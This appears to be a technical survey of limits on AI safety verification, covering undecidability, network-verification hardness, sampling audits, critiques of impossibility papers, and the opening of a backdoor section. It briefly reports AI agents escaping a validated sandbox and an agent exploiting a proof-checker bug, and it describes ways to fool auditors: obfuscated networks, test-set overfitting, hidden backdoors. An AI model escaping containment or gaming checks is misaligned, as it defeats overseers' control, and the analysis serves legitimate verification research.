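The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose a procedure H could always solve it. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G receives its own code, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

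To apply this to safety, let the failure be some forbidden action, such as deleting a customer's records. For any program M and input w, an auditor can mechanically write a new program P that does the following:

1. Simulate M on w without taking any outside action.
2. If the simulation stops, perform the forbidden action.

P is safe exactly when M never stops on w. A procedure that decided safety for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The proof of the general theorem is the same, except that step 2 starts some program that differs, in the property under study, from a program that runs forever without producing anything.

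An example program in Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran on it, up to a million steps, but certifying it would mean proving the conjecture.

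Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, so it does not quite cover forbidden actions. Two programs can compute the same function while only one of them takes a forbidden action along the way. The reduction from the halting problem covers such actions directly. It requires only that some program is unsafe and that running a harmless simulation first neither causes nor prevents the violation.

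### Why violations have witnesses and safety does not

Kang and Kim also describe an asymmetry between showing that a program is unsafe and showing that it is safe. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has committed a violation. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. Then:

**P is unsafe: there exist x and s such that Viol(P, x, s)**

**P is safe: for all x and s, not Viol(P, x, s)**

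Logicians call the first form Σ1 and the second Π1. A true Σ1 statement has a finite witness, which here is the input and the number of steps that produce the violation. Because a Π1 statement covers infinitely many cases, no finite list of tests that find no violation can establish it.

No other kind of machine-checkable certificate can cover every safe program either. If every safe program had a certificate and no unsafe program did, an auditor could search for a violation and a certificate at the same time. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the auditor could decide whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

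Kang and Kim prove that any computable search for violations with a computable stopping rule reports "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, even if an AI model trained on every known exploit guides the search. A better model finds more violations within a given budget, but failing to find one still doesn't prove safety. They cite an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents escaped by combining several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

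### What an auditor can still prove

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about all programs, but it does not stop an auditor from proving that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant. An invariant is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation.

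For example, suppose a program starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and would perform the forbidden action if it ever reached an odd number. The program never halts, so no test can run it to completion. But a short proof shows that it never performs the forbidden action, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number always gives another even number.

A proof of this kind still depends on things it does not establish. Kang and Kim list four:

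- The software that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs.
- The logical theory behind the proof must be consistent.
- The formal definition of a violation must capture what people mean by one.
- The mathematical model of the program must match the deployed system.

Proof checkers have bugs. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed an error that an OpenAI agent had exploited to derive a contradiction. The neural-network verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested failed instead because the model did not match the system.

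Any sound auditor also fails to certify some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program. It searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program would therefore be unsafe if the auditor issued that certificate, so a sound auditor never issues it. As a result, the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe but uncertified. It need not be much longer than the auditor's code. For four simple auditors of 64 to 409 characters, the construction added fewer than 950 characters.

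### Failure rates are undecidable too

Rice's theorem also applies to the distributional guarantee, even though that guarantee allows some failures. "The failure rate under D is at most ε" is a semantic property when failure depends on the program's output, and it is non-trivial for any ε below 1. A program can ignore its input, simulate M on w, and fail if the simulation stops. Its failure rate is then 1 if M stops on w and 0 if it doesn't, so anyone who could always decide whether the rate is at most ε could solve the halting problem.

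Requiring every run to end does not make the exact question decidable if inputs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose the input is a whole number n = 0, 1, 2, …, which occurs with probability 2^−(n+1). Let the program fail on input 9, which has probability 1/1,024, and on every larger n for which M stops on w within n steps. Every run of this program ends. Its failure rate is 1/1,024 if M never stops on w, and higher if it does. No procedure can decide for every M and w whether M stops, so none can always decide whether the failure rate exceeds 1/1,024.

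Estimating the rate is easy, however. Inputs above 40 have a total probability of less than 5 × 10^−13, so running the program on the numbers 0 to 40 determines its failure rate to within that margin. Only the exact comparison with the threshold is undecidable.

If runs may go on forever, it may be impossible even to estimate the failure rate. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) shows that, for programs that make random choices, a procedure can approximate expected outcomes arbitrarily closely from below, but not in general from above. A failure rate is the expected value of fail(x), so an auditor can raise a lower bound on it by trying more inputs for longer. A safety certificate needs an upper bound, which may never come down because any run that has not ended could still fail.

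### How sampling escapes

Random sampling gives upper bounds on failure rates without contradicting Rice's theorem. A sampling auditor accepts a probability δ of certifying wrongly, but accepting this error does not by itself avoid the theorem. Pérez-Acle proves that if a randomised procedure gave the right verdict on every program with probability at least 2/3, a deterministic procedure could decide the property. The deterministic procedure would run the randomised one on every possible sequence of coin flips, at increasing lengths, and add up the share that led to each verdict. The right verdict's share would eventually exceed one half, while the wrong verdict's share could never exceed one third.

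Sampling also does not give the right answer for every program. For example, a model with a failure rate of one in 2 million satisfies the claim "at most one in a million" but passes the 3-million-sample test only about 22% of the time. The test reliably rejects bad models but leaves many acceptable ones near the threshold uncertified.

Finally, sampling requires every run to end within a known time. If the auditor stops each run after T steps, a sample with no failures bounds only the failure rate within those T steps. A program that waits for T steps and then fails on every input would pass the test. An ordinary network performs a fixed number of operations per input, so it easily meets this requirement. For an agent, the certificate has to state the time limit and the deployment has to enforce it.

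### Which requirements evidence can confirm

"Never perform a forbidden action" is only one kind of requirement. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the set and never confirms one outside it. The procedure may run forever on the programs outside. He considers requirements about visible behaviour, such as actions, published values and answers, and proves when a program's compliance or violation is confirmable:

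**a set is confirmable exactly when a mechanically listable collection of finite records settles membership in it**

Each record describes events on finitely many inputs, and a program belongs to the set if its behaviour includes everything in at least one record. So nothing a program does later can remove it from a confirmable set. Safety is not confirmable because a program that has done nothing forbidden so far may still do something forbidden later.

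| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same values whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Call the audit log on a specified input | No | Yes |

The secrecy requirement compares two runs of a program that differ only in a secret value. If the runs have published the same values so far, they may still differ later. If one run has published less than the other, the program may have leaked the secret, or that run may just be slower. For the third requirement, a program that has answered a thousand requests may not answer the next one, and a request without an answer may still get one.

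Pérez-Acle advises people who need checkable guarantees to require a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Many safety requirements cannot take this form because they exist to exclude something. For those, he recommends enforcing the rule while the program runs, limiting the program's running time, or accepting only a checkable subset of safe programs.

### What a time limit changes

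If a program may run for at most T steps on a given input, an auditor can decide whether it performs a forbidden action by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Suppose a checker reads code and gives its verdict in far fewer than T steps. Someone can then make the checker wrong by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe".

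An always-correct checker must therefore run for about T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor on standard machine models. These programs can be short, because writing down T takes only about log T bits. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs built to contradict them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time.

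Limited memory has a similar effect. A deterministic program with m bits of state can be in at most 2^m states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must repeat a state, and from then on it only repeats earlier behaviour. Running it for 2^m steps therefore shows whether it is safe on that input. But Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs a number of steps proportional to 2^m in the worst case.

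### How often the obstruction arises

These theorems show that hard programs exist but not how common they are. To measure this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted the unsafe ones that had not yet produced a violation.

| Length of test | Unsafe programs missed |
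|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 16 steps | 2.9% of those with 24 instructions |
| 32 steps | 0.2% of those with 24 instructions |
| 64 steps | 2 programs in the whole experiment |
| 128 steps or more | None |

The 8-step test missed no unsafe programs of length 4, but the share it missed rose steadily with program length. Most unsafe programs still failed early, with a median first violation between steps 2 and 6 at every length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones, because random programs rarely delay their violations, while someone who knows the length of the test can write a program that violates only after the test ends.

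The experiment supports this conclusion only for the kind of program he generated, which was a random sequence of simple instructions. Training produces neural networks by a very different process. He also left out programs whose long-run behaviour his methods could not determine, and violations may occur very late in some of these, so the zero in the last row applies only to programs he could classify.

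Longer tests did not help with every requirement either. For secrecy, tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases he examined, the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so their outputs never matched when the test stopped.

### Whether the theorem reaches neural networks

A fixed network with inputs of bounded size is a finite function. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a standard feed-forward network, which passes data through a fixed series of layers, always finishes. If its input has L bits, an auditor can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the failure test to each output. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, but there are too many inputs to run in practice,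 since even the 128-bit toy model from earlier has 2^128. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that checking an alignment property on all inputs is computationally hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation.

A language model runs in a loop, adding one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. Nothing guarantees that this token will appear, so providers impose a maximum length, which makes each answer a finite computation. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent adds another loop around the model. The agent may call the model repeatedly, write notes to files and run code. If nothing limits its steps or memory, it can carry out any computation, and Rice's theorem applies.

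The same problem can arise with a single agent because of the inputs it accepts. Suppose an agent runs any program that a user submits, with no time limit. A procedure that determined, for every request, whether the agent would take a forbidden action would again solve the halting problem.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking, every question about a closed system running on one is decidable. Kang and Kim argue that this makes little practical difference to someone who relies on testing. A machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10^301 possible states, and real machines have billions of bits. Testing therefore always leaves some states unchecked, and only a proof that does not go through them one by one can cover them.

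### Arguments that AI safety cannot be verified

Several recent papers draw broader conclusions from results of this kind, and some go further than their proofs allow. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single interactions, each consisting of an input, an output and a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an interaction x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write P(x) for "this interaction complies with its policy". Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory and all sufficiently large n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form

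**P(x) and K(x) > n**

If it could, a short program could search all proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. The program's length would grow only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, contradicting K(x) > n.

Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity. This does not follow, because the argument shows only that the theory cannot prove the combined statement. The part it cannot prove may be K(x) > n, which a verifier does not need to prove. If the policy is "the answer contains at most 500 words", a verifier can count the words however complex the text is. Hasan also recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction, which presupposes that such proofs exist.

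Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a result that is closer to auditing. They show that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and it reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human can prove the solution.

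In the simplest version of the proof, a program runs the system to check whether the program itself always stops. If the system outputs yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system cannot output yes, so people who trust the system can prove that the program stops, even though the system can never confirm it. The same argument applies to checks for harmful behaviour, provided that the system always finishes and is not harmful itself.

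The proof is valid, but its standard for "human-level" is demanding, because a system that fails on a single contrived program doesn't meet it. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result is about worst cases and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human advantage also depends on assuming that the system is accurate. For auditing, the result confirms that a sound auditor must sometimes decline to answer, but a bank could refuse to buy a classifier that consults its own auditor.

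### Building systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that undecidability rules out a procedure for checking every possible AI system, but they argue that developers can choose a system whose design guarantees the property being checked. They propose limiting the number of steps every system can take, so that it always reaches a final state. They also describe a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a default output known to pass. The filtered system satisfies the test whatever the original model does, as long as the model and the test both finish.

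They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable. That is true if the inputs have bounded size, as in their network example, but false in general. Rice had already extended his theorem to programs that always finish. Pérez-Acle gives the simple example of a program that outputs 1 on input n if M stops on w within n steps, and 0 otherwise. Every run ends, but "never outputs 1" is true exactly when M never stops on w. Exhaustive checking is therefore possible, even in principle, only if both the system's running time and the size of its inputs are limited.

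Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to the proposal on other grounds. He concedes that an auditor can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe. But he argues that a system able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might become, and that no procedure can decide in general whether all of those configurations are safe. The objection has force for self-modifying systems, but it does not affect an audit of one fixed model whose certificate lapses when the model changes.

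Gumbau Mezquita also applies Rice's theorem to the modifications themselves. He proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve the program's safety status. He concludes from this that lasting certification is possible only for systems that eventually stop changing what they compute.

A small example contradicts that conclusion. Let "safe" mean that a program answers every input and never answers 7, and let each modification add 1 to all the program's answers. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem, since it turns a safe program that always answers 6 into an unsafe one. But a program that starts by always answering 8 will always answer 9 after one modification, 10 after two, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though it never stops changing. Undecidability applies to the collection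 of all programs and doesn't prevent a proof about this one.

In another theorem, he shows that for any finite set of test inputs known in advance, one can construct a system that passes on those inputs and fails on all others. This is a good reason not to publish a fixed test set and rely on it. Fresh random samples from a broad distribution, drawn after the developer has handed over the model, would expose such a system, because it would fail on almost all of them.

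Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose safety is decidable may still be unsafe, and that deciding whether it is safe may take far too much computation. They suggest designing systems so that checking takes on the order of 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. Even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second, so an auditor of a finite network needs a method that doesn't try every case.

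## How hard it is to verify a finite network

Whether a finite network ever fails is decidable, but trying every input would take much too long. An auditor who reads the weights can often find the answer far faster, but no known method is fast on every network.

### The verification question

Most results concern ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a number z, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A verification problem consists of a network N, a region P of inputs and a rule for the outputs. The region is usually a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. The rule consists of linear inequalities, such as "the score for 'deny' stays above the score for 'approve'". The question is:

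**is there an input x in P for which N(x) breaks the rule?**

If the answer is yes, anyone can check the offending input by running the network on it. If the answer is no, the universal safety claim holds for P.

The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

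### A logical formula written as a network

The proof translates logical formulas into networks. Take three variables a, b and c, each either true or false, and the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)

The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all three clauses true. 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, is to decide this for formulas with any number of variables and three terms per clause.

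Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, set out the translation that Katz and colleagues used. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. If the terms of a clause add up to S, the clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − S), which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The three clauses above become

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(a − b + c − 1)

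y₃ = 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

and the network outputs y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃. This sum reaches 3 exactly when every clause is true. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the middle clause is false and y is 2. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, all three clauses are true and y is 3.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, which Marzari and colleagues assume for simplicity. Setting every input to 1/2 gives S = 1.5 for any clause with three terms, so y would reach 3 even for an unsatisfiable formula. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks that solve this with a second output, which is positive whenever an input is a fraction. One function that can do the job is

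t(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let the second output be u = t(a) + t(b) + t(c), and let the rule forbid outputs with y ≥ 3 and u ≤ 0. An input between 0 and 1 breaks the rule exactly when it is a choice of true and false that satisfies the formula.

The example needs nine hidden neurons in a single layer. A formula with v variables and k clauses needs k + 2v, so the translation is quick and the network stays small, even though each added variable doubles the number of possible truth assignments. A verifier that was fast on every such network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

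### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as problems grow. It does not determine how long a verifier will take on a typical trained network, or even on every network that encodes a formula. Ladner and colleagues describe a test set of 100 such networks, built from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas are unsatisfiable, so a correct verdict on the largest of these means ruling out up to 2^100 assignments. Four verifiers settled all 100 cases, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

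Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, whose program rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A developer could do the same to frustrate an auditor.

### Exact search

Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing z on unchanged, or inactive, giving 0. Once an auditor fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function on the part of the region where those states occur, and standard linear programming can quickly find whether that part contains a violation. An exact verifier that splits on neurons works as follows:

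1. Pick a neuron that could be in either state.
2. Split the problem into a case where it is active and a case where it is inactive.
3. Bound the network's output in each case, and discard the case if the bounds prove that the rule holds.
4. Keep splitting the remaining cases until one yields a counterexample or none is left.

The function t from the previous example shows this on a small scale. Suppose the rule is that t(x) never exceeds 0.8 for x between 0 and 1. The neuron ReLU(x) is always active there, so only ReLU(2x − 1) needs a split. If that neuron is inactive, x is at most 1/2 and t(x) = x. If it is active, x is at least 1/2 and t(x) = x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. The output is at most 1/2 in both cases, which proves the rule.

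With n undecided neurons there may be 2^n cases. Researchers often test verification methods on the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has 300 neurons, so there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases. In practice most combinations of neuron states never occur or are ruled out early, but this is not guaranteed.

### Bound propagation

A faster approach passes the whole region through the network at once. The simplest version tracks a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. For t on the same interval, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(2x − 1), so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1/2, but these bounds do not rule out a value above 0.8, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bounds are loose because they allow ReLU(x) to be 1 while ReLU(2x − 1) is 0, although no single x in the interval produces both values.

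Better versions keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For any number α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz, which gives

t(x) ≤ x − α(2x − 1)

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side still reaches 1 somewhere on the interval. With α = 1/2, it equals 1/2 everywhere, which proves the rule without splitting. A poor choice of α loosens the bound but never makes it false, so a verifier can search freely for a good one.

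Bound propagation takes polynomial time and is sound but not complete. The strongest tools combine it with exact search. They propagate bounds first and split a neuron or the input region only where the answer is still unknown.

### What verifiers can handle

In the 2026 competition, 13 tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving the rule or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

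| Task | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier checks | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice to pilots over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same label throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label under small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
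| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label under small changes to one image | 178 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label under changes to between one and all pixel values of one image | 18 of 18 |

The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per check. The image results concern local robustness, so even the proofs for the 138-million-parameter network cover only inputs close to particular images.

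The 94% covers only problems selected by the people who proposed them, so it is not a success rate for trained networks in general. For example, the CIFAR-100 proposers removed images that a simple method could already verify. One proposer's preparatory tests are a better guide to typical cases. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images on each of six image classifiers, and failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% of the 60,000 checks and on 14% of those for one network. These classifiers were trained with a method meant to make robustness provable, so ordinary ones may well be harder to verify.

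Verifying the sentence classifier is far from verifying a language model. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and its inputs are numerical summaries that a much larger language model produces from sentences. The proof covers the classifier but not the larger model, so it cannot guarantee that the summary of every paraphrase falls inside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. It checks whether small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt can change the predicted next token. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 gave some wrong results. A factor of 2 gave none in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but it lowered the share of verified cases at one size of change from 54% to 40%. Because the factor comes from testing,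 the results are evidence of robustness near those prompts rather than strict proofs.

### Wrong verdicts and rounded numbers

A verification tool can give wrong answers even if its algorithm is sound. Eight of the 13 competitors gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. On the vision-transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had filtered out problems with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof there. ACT was also penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks, so an auditor would want independent confirmation of the 77 extra proofs.

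Another benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A deliberately simple tool, which follows the network's gradients towards bad outputs and then tries bound propagation, found none. Vibecheck found 39 and gave no wrong verdicts. Exact search can therefore find failures that a standard attack misses, at least on small networks.

Even a correct proof may not hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and, as Szász and colleagues showed, rounding can change a network's behaviour. The competition's rules allow for this problem. Ladner and colleagues run each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the input is allowed but the output misses the violation threshold by up to 10^−4, the tool that proposed it keeps its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Two tools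 can therefore give contradictory verdicts on the same problem without either being penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes such borderline results reproducible but does not make them valid on every machine.

A proof about exact arithmetic also holds for the deployed system if the network obeys the rule by a margin larger than any rounding error that system can produce. The auditor then needs a proven bound on that error for the actual hardware and software. Alternatively, the verifier can include rounding in its calculations, as PyRAT, the third-placed tool, does when it runs on ordinary processors.

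### Transformers

Language models use the transformer architecture, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which read a whole text and output a number. They ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one text, meaning that it outputs 1 for that text. This covers safety questions, such as whether the encoder accepts any text that breaks a rule.

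The answer depends on the limits placed on the encoder:

| Limits on the encoder | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|
| Any text length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable for some classes of encoder |
| Any text length, precision that grows with the logarithm of the length | Still undecidable for some classes |
| Text of at most n tokens | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete for sufficiently expressive classes, depending on how the problem states n |
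| Any text length, numbers with a fixed number of bits | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder may represent positions in any way |

NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method, even if P equals NP.

The two entries for texts of at most n tokens differ only in how one measures the size of the problem. If n is written in binary, a limit of 1,000 tokens takes only ten digits to state, so writing down a counterexample can take time exponential in the length of that description. If the size includes the full length of the text, the problem is NP-complete, like verification of ReLU networks. The second measure suits an auditor of a model with a fixed context length, who must be able to run the model on a full-length text anyway.

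Rounding to a fixed number of bits has much the same effect as limiting length, because it restricts how finely the encoder can distinguish positions. But these too are worst-case results. Sälzer and colleagues note that all existing verification methods for transformers are incomplete, so the theorems do not apply directly to those methods.

### Counting failures and estimating their share

An auditor might ask how many inputs fail rather than whether any does. In the three-variable example, five of the eight choices satisfy the formula, so exactly five inputs break the rule. Marzari and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting is at least as hard as verification, because an exact count shows whether any input fails. Most researchers believe it is much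 harder.

Their exact method splits the input region until every part is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took three to four hours. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. They also give an approximate method, which repeatedly splits the region and keeps one side at random, then counts the unsafe inputs exactly in the small part that remains and scales the result up. For one ACAS Xu network, this method took four hours to show, with at least 99% confidence, that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the region break a rule.

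Plain random sampling gives an answer of this kind much faster. If a share p of inputs fails, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the share p̂ in n random samples satisfies

**Pr(|p̂ − p| > γ) ≤ 2e^(−2nγ²)**

About 26,500 samples are enough for an error γ of one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. A network as small as ACAS Xu can process them in under a second. The resulting interval is two percentage points wide, compared with an average of 2.83 for Marzari and colleagues' method on the ACAS Xu networks that break this rule.

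The difficulty therefore depends heavily on the kind of answer the auditor needs:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any input fail? | NP-complete |
| Exactly how many inputs fail? | #P-complete |
| What share fails, to within a factor of two? | NP-hard |
| What share fails, to within one percentage point? | About 26,500 random samples for 99% confidence |

Estimating a network's failure rate to within a factor of two is hard because doing so answers the verification question. The estimate must be zero if no input fails and above zero if any input does. An estimate that can be off by one percentage point may not distinguish these two cases.

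### A trilemma for auditors

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no auditor can be sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time) at once, because of a semantic barrier and a statistical one. The semantic barrier is that verification is computationally hard, and undecidable where Rice's theorem applies. The statistical barrier is that an auditor can examine only a limited number of inputs, and a safe and an unsafe system may give the same outputs on all of them. Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP.

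Agarwal gives the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when its input x, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned version with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so an auditor who tests no input in that range cannot tell them apart.

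An auditor limited to queries does face this barrier. A flawless model and the 128-bit toy model differ on only one string, so a sound black-box auditor with a realistic number of queries must refuse to certify either. The threshold classifier illustrates this barrier poorly, because an auditor who knows the rule can submit x = 0.05. An output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, so this test certifies every aligned version except the one with θ exactly equal to 0.05.

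The argument fails for a white-box auditor. Agarwal defines an auditor as a procedure that receives the system itself, but the proof assumes that two systems that answer every query identically must get the same verdict. An auditor who reads the classifier's parameter sees 0.04 in one case and 0.06 in the other, without making any queries. If P equalled NP, an auditor could also read a ReLU network's weights and decide in polynomial time whether any input in a box breaks a linear rule. That auditor would be sound, complete and tractable, so for these networks the trilemma depends on P and NP being different. Where verification is undecidable or NEXPTIME-hard, the trilemma would hold even if P equalled NP, but for computational rather than statistical reasons.

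Agarwal also reports an experiment as confirmation, using a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons that was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Simple interval bounds certified a smaller square with 49% of the area but were inconclusive for squares with 64% or more. This result shows that interval bounds are loose, not that every auditor faces a barrier. Thirty-two neurons can divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and an exact verifier could check each piece with linear programming. The network had also reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property may be false on the full square.

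### The "Alignment Trap"

A tolerance for rare failures might seem to avoid the hardness of the universal claim. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that it does not, and that verification remains coNP-complete "even for non-zero error tolerances". (A problem is coNP-complete if the opposite question, here whether the model is unsafe, is NP-complete.)

The proof takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a model that is unsafe exactly where the formula is false. If the formula is always true, the failure rate is 0. Otherwise at least one of the 2^m inputs fails, and the rate is at least 2^−m. Deciding whether the rate is at most ε is therefore hard for any ε below 2^−m. But a tolerance that small allows no failures, so the theorem shows only that the universal claim is hard to verify.

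Yao nevertheless applies the result to practical tolerances such as 10^−9. That tolerance is below 2^−m only when m is 29 or less, and such a model has at most 537 million inputs, few enough to test every one. As m grows, the proof covers only smaller and smaller tolerances, so it becomes less relevant to a fixed standard like 10^−9.

It can still be hard to decide exactly whether a failure rate is above 10^−9, because a single input may change the answer. An auditor can avoid this difficulty by accepting either verdict for rates between 10^−10 and 10^−9. For example, the auditor could test 6.3 billion random inputs and pass the model if at most two fail. This test would reject a model with a rate above 10^−9 at least 95% of the time, and pass a model with a rate below 10^−10 at least 97% of the time. It takes a lot of computation, but the number of inputs needed does not grow with the size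 of the model.

Yao offers a more general theorem intended to extend impossibility results from zero tolerance to any positive tolerance. Its proof requires every model that meets a looser tolerance to also meet a stricter one, but only the converse is guaranteed. The theorem's assumptions also undermine it, because they require the failure rate to change continuously with the weights. If a perfectly safe model exists, then for any positive tolerance, all models with sufficiently similar weights have failure rates below it.

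Another argument uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Yao describes a model that is unsafe whenever the first bit of the function's output is 1, and claims that finding an unsafe input would take exponential effort. But about half of all inputs are unsafe, so the chance that 20 random tests find none of them is about one in a million. Cryptography can hide failures from an auditor only if the failures are also too rare for sampling to find, as they are in a well-made backdoor.

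## What an undetectable backdoor rules out

A dishonest trainer can choose where a model fails and try to pick places no auditor will look. Earlier researchers often called a backdoor undetectable because existing tools missed it, though a better tool could later detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead defined a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it, even with methods not yet invented.

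### The definition

The definition involves three procedures, all of which run in polynomial time:

- Train is the agreed training procedure. It draws labelled examples from D and returns an honest classifier h.
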